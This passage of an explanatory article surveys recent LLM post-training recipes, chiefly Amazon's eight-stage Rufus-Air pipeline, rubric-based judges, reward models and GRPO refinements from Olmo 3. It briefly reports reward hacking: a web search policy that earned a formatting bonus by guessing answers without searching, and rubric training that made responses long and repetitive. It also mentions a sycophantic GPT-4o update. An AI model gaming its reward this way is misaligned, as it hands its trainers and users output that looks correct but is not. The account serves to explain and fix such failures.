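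*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a small comparison that varies the rubric judge and the training method separately. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the scores are averages over two chat benchmarks.

| Judge | DPO | Repeated rounds of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM | 48.6 | 51.3 |
| Rubric-ARM, the newer judge | 51.7 | 53.4 |

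The newer judge added 3.1 and 2.1 points, and repeated rounds added 2.7 and 1.7. The two changes were therefore worth about the same.

Researchers have not settled how accurate such judges need to be. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to errors in the reward. Its experiments use GRPO with rubrics for health questions, and the judge checks three criteria at a time with little reasoning. If so, the reward must be good enough, but improving it further brings little. Malik and colleagues found much the same with learned reward models.

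### Rufus-Air, from start to finish

Amazon's *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) is one of the best-documented recent recipes. It starts from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an openly available model that uses 12 billion of its 106 billion parameters for each token, and trains it in eight stages on machines with eight GPUs each. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that applies clipping to whole responses instead of single tokens.

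| Stage | Source of the reward | Optimiser | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | None | – | 64 |
| Reasoning | Program checks the answer | GSPO | 8 |
| Coding | Tests | GSPO | 32 |
| Instruction following | Rubric, checked by programs and an AI judge | GRPO | 8 |
| General tool use | Program checks the final state | GRPO | 16 |
| Coding with tools | Tests | GRPO | 16 |
| Web search | AI judge compares the answer with a known one | GRPO | 16 |
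| RLHF | Learned reward model | GRPO | 9 |

The order of the training stages depends mainly on how easily the policy could exploit each reward. RLHF comes last to minimize the time spent training on its reward, which is the easiest to exploit.

For that stage, the team used an open 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project and trained on the policy's own responses. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, but the team did not use the dataset's human labels. At each step, the policy generated five responses to each of 768 prompts. The team released the model from step 29, after roughly 110,000 responses, about a ninth of the number OpenAI used for summaries in 2020.

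A length penalty lowered the scores of overlong responses, but only if those scores were positive. Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine the zero point this rule depends on. The preferred responses in HH-RLHF averaged −4.23, so an overlong response with a typical score for that dataset would have received no penalty.

RLHF raised the win rate on the difficult prompts of Arena-Hard v2, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. Other benchmarks the team monitored moved by at most 1.3 points. On creative writing, the finished model still trailed the original developer's version of GLM-4.5-Air, which scored 60.3%. Chang and colleagues note that they haven't tried a reward model tuned for style.

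Choosing the prompts took several attempts. Unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts made the model worse at coding and following instructions, so the team removed examples with empty or otherwise defective responses, which left 75,815. Prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, raised reward slowly and made the model worse at scientific reasoning. The team believes this happened because the reward model couldn't score those requests reliably.

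That failure would have been hard to predict from the dataset. The reward model separated preferred from rejected responses by an average of 6.7 points on HelpSteer3, compared with 4.2 points on HH-RLHF. But Razin and colleagues showed that the separation that matters is between responses the policy itself writes.

RLHF used a small part of the compute. Supervised fine-tuning ran for about 13 days on 64 machines, or about 832 machine-days, and was the largest use of compute the team could account for. The stages with tools also had other costs, including about $10,000 a month to maintain the isolated environments where the model's code ran.

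Amazon commissioned no new human annotation for this, but other projects had already done much of the work. People had checked some of the labels used to train the Skywork reward model, and many answers in the fine-tuning data came from models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

Several training problems came from the reward, and the team fixed them by changing it. In the web search stage, the policy learned to earn the bonus for correct formatting by guessing answers without searching, so the team removed the bonus. When rubrics for instruction following included optional qualities as well as requirements, responses grew long and repetitive because training pushed the policy to satisfy every item. Limiting the rubrics to requirements made responses shorter.

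### Where the optimiser needs more work

Long reasoning runs have made the details of the optimiser more important. A model may write tens of thousands of tokens before its answer, and a program then gives the whole attempt a single 1 or 0. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's account of a later family of models, lists seven changes to GRPO for training of this kind. They include:

- Discarding prompts on which every response gets the same reward, since these teach the policy nothing, and replacing them so that each batch stays full.
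- Averaging the loss over all tokens in the batch instead of over each response separately, which avoids a bias related to length.
- Letting a token's probability rise further in one update than it can fall.
- Correcting for small differences between the program that generates text and the one that trains the model, which can give the same token different probabilities.

The recipe also drops the KL penalty, and the team reports that this caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. The reward still combines program checks for mathematics, code and precise instructions with an AI judge's scores for general chat, which makes up about a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts.

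Rufus-Air directly tests one such detail, GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences in reward. If 15 of 16 responses get 0 and the AI judge gives the other one 0.1 for partial credit, that response has an advantage of 3.75 after the division, the same as if it had earned the full point.

Chang and colleagues trained two web search policies that differed only in whether they used this division. The policy without it scored higher at every matched check on 200 held-out questions, ranging from 55.8% to 64.8%, compared with 49.7% to 58.7% for the other. A gap of about 6 points is large for a change to one line of the algorithm. The gap also partly reflects the reward, because the division does the most harm when the judge is noisy.

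The same team found the opposite in the reasoning stage, where programs checked the answers. It says progress there depended more on choosing suitable prompts than on the details of the algorithm. The team removed problems that the policy almost always or never solved, because the policy could learn little from them. It based its conclusion about prompts on experience with the training runs, not on a controlled comparison.

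Any policy gradient method would need some of the new engineering. GLM-4.5-Air sends each token through only some parts of its network, and the generation and training programs can route the same token differently. The team recorded the routes used during generation and reused them during training. In the coding stage, between 11% and 28% of responses reached the limit of 64,000 tokens and so provided no training signal. Doubling the limit solved this, and scores began to rise again.

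### What the recipes leave out

These examples come from the developers who publish most, and they may not represent the field. Chang and colleagues complain that accounts of this kind of training, with a few exceptions such as Tülu 3, usually leave out details another team would need. OpenAI, for example, didn't name the algorithm in its account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Outsiders can't tell from such accounts how the leading laboratories divide their spending, or whether they still train a value model.

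A method's popularity is also a poor measure of its quality. The Tülu 3 team chose DPO partly because they could run many experiments in the time one PPO run would take. GRPO needs less memory than PPO because it has no value model, and this saving matters more as policies grow. A laboratory with more compute might reasonably choose differently from the same results.
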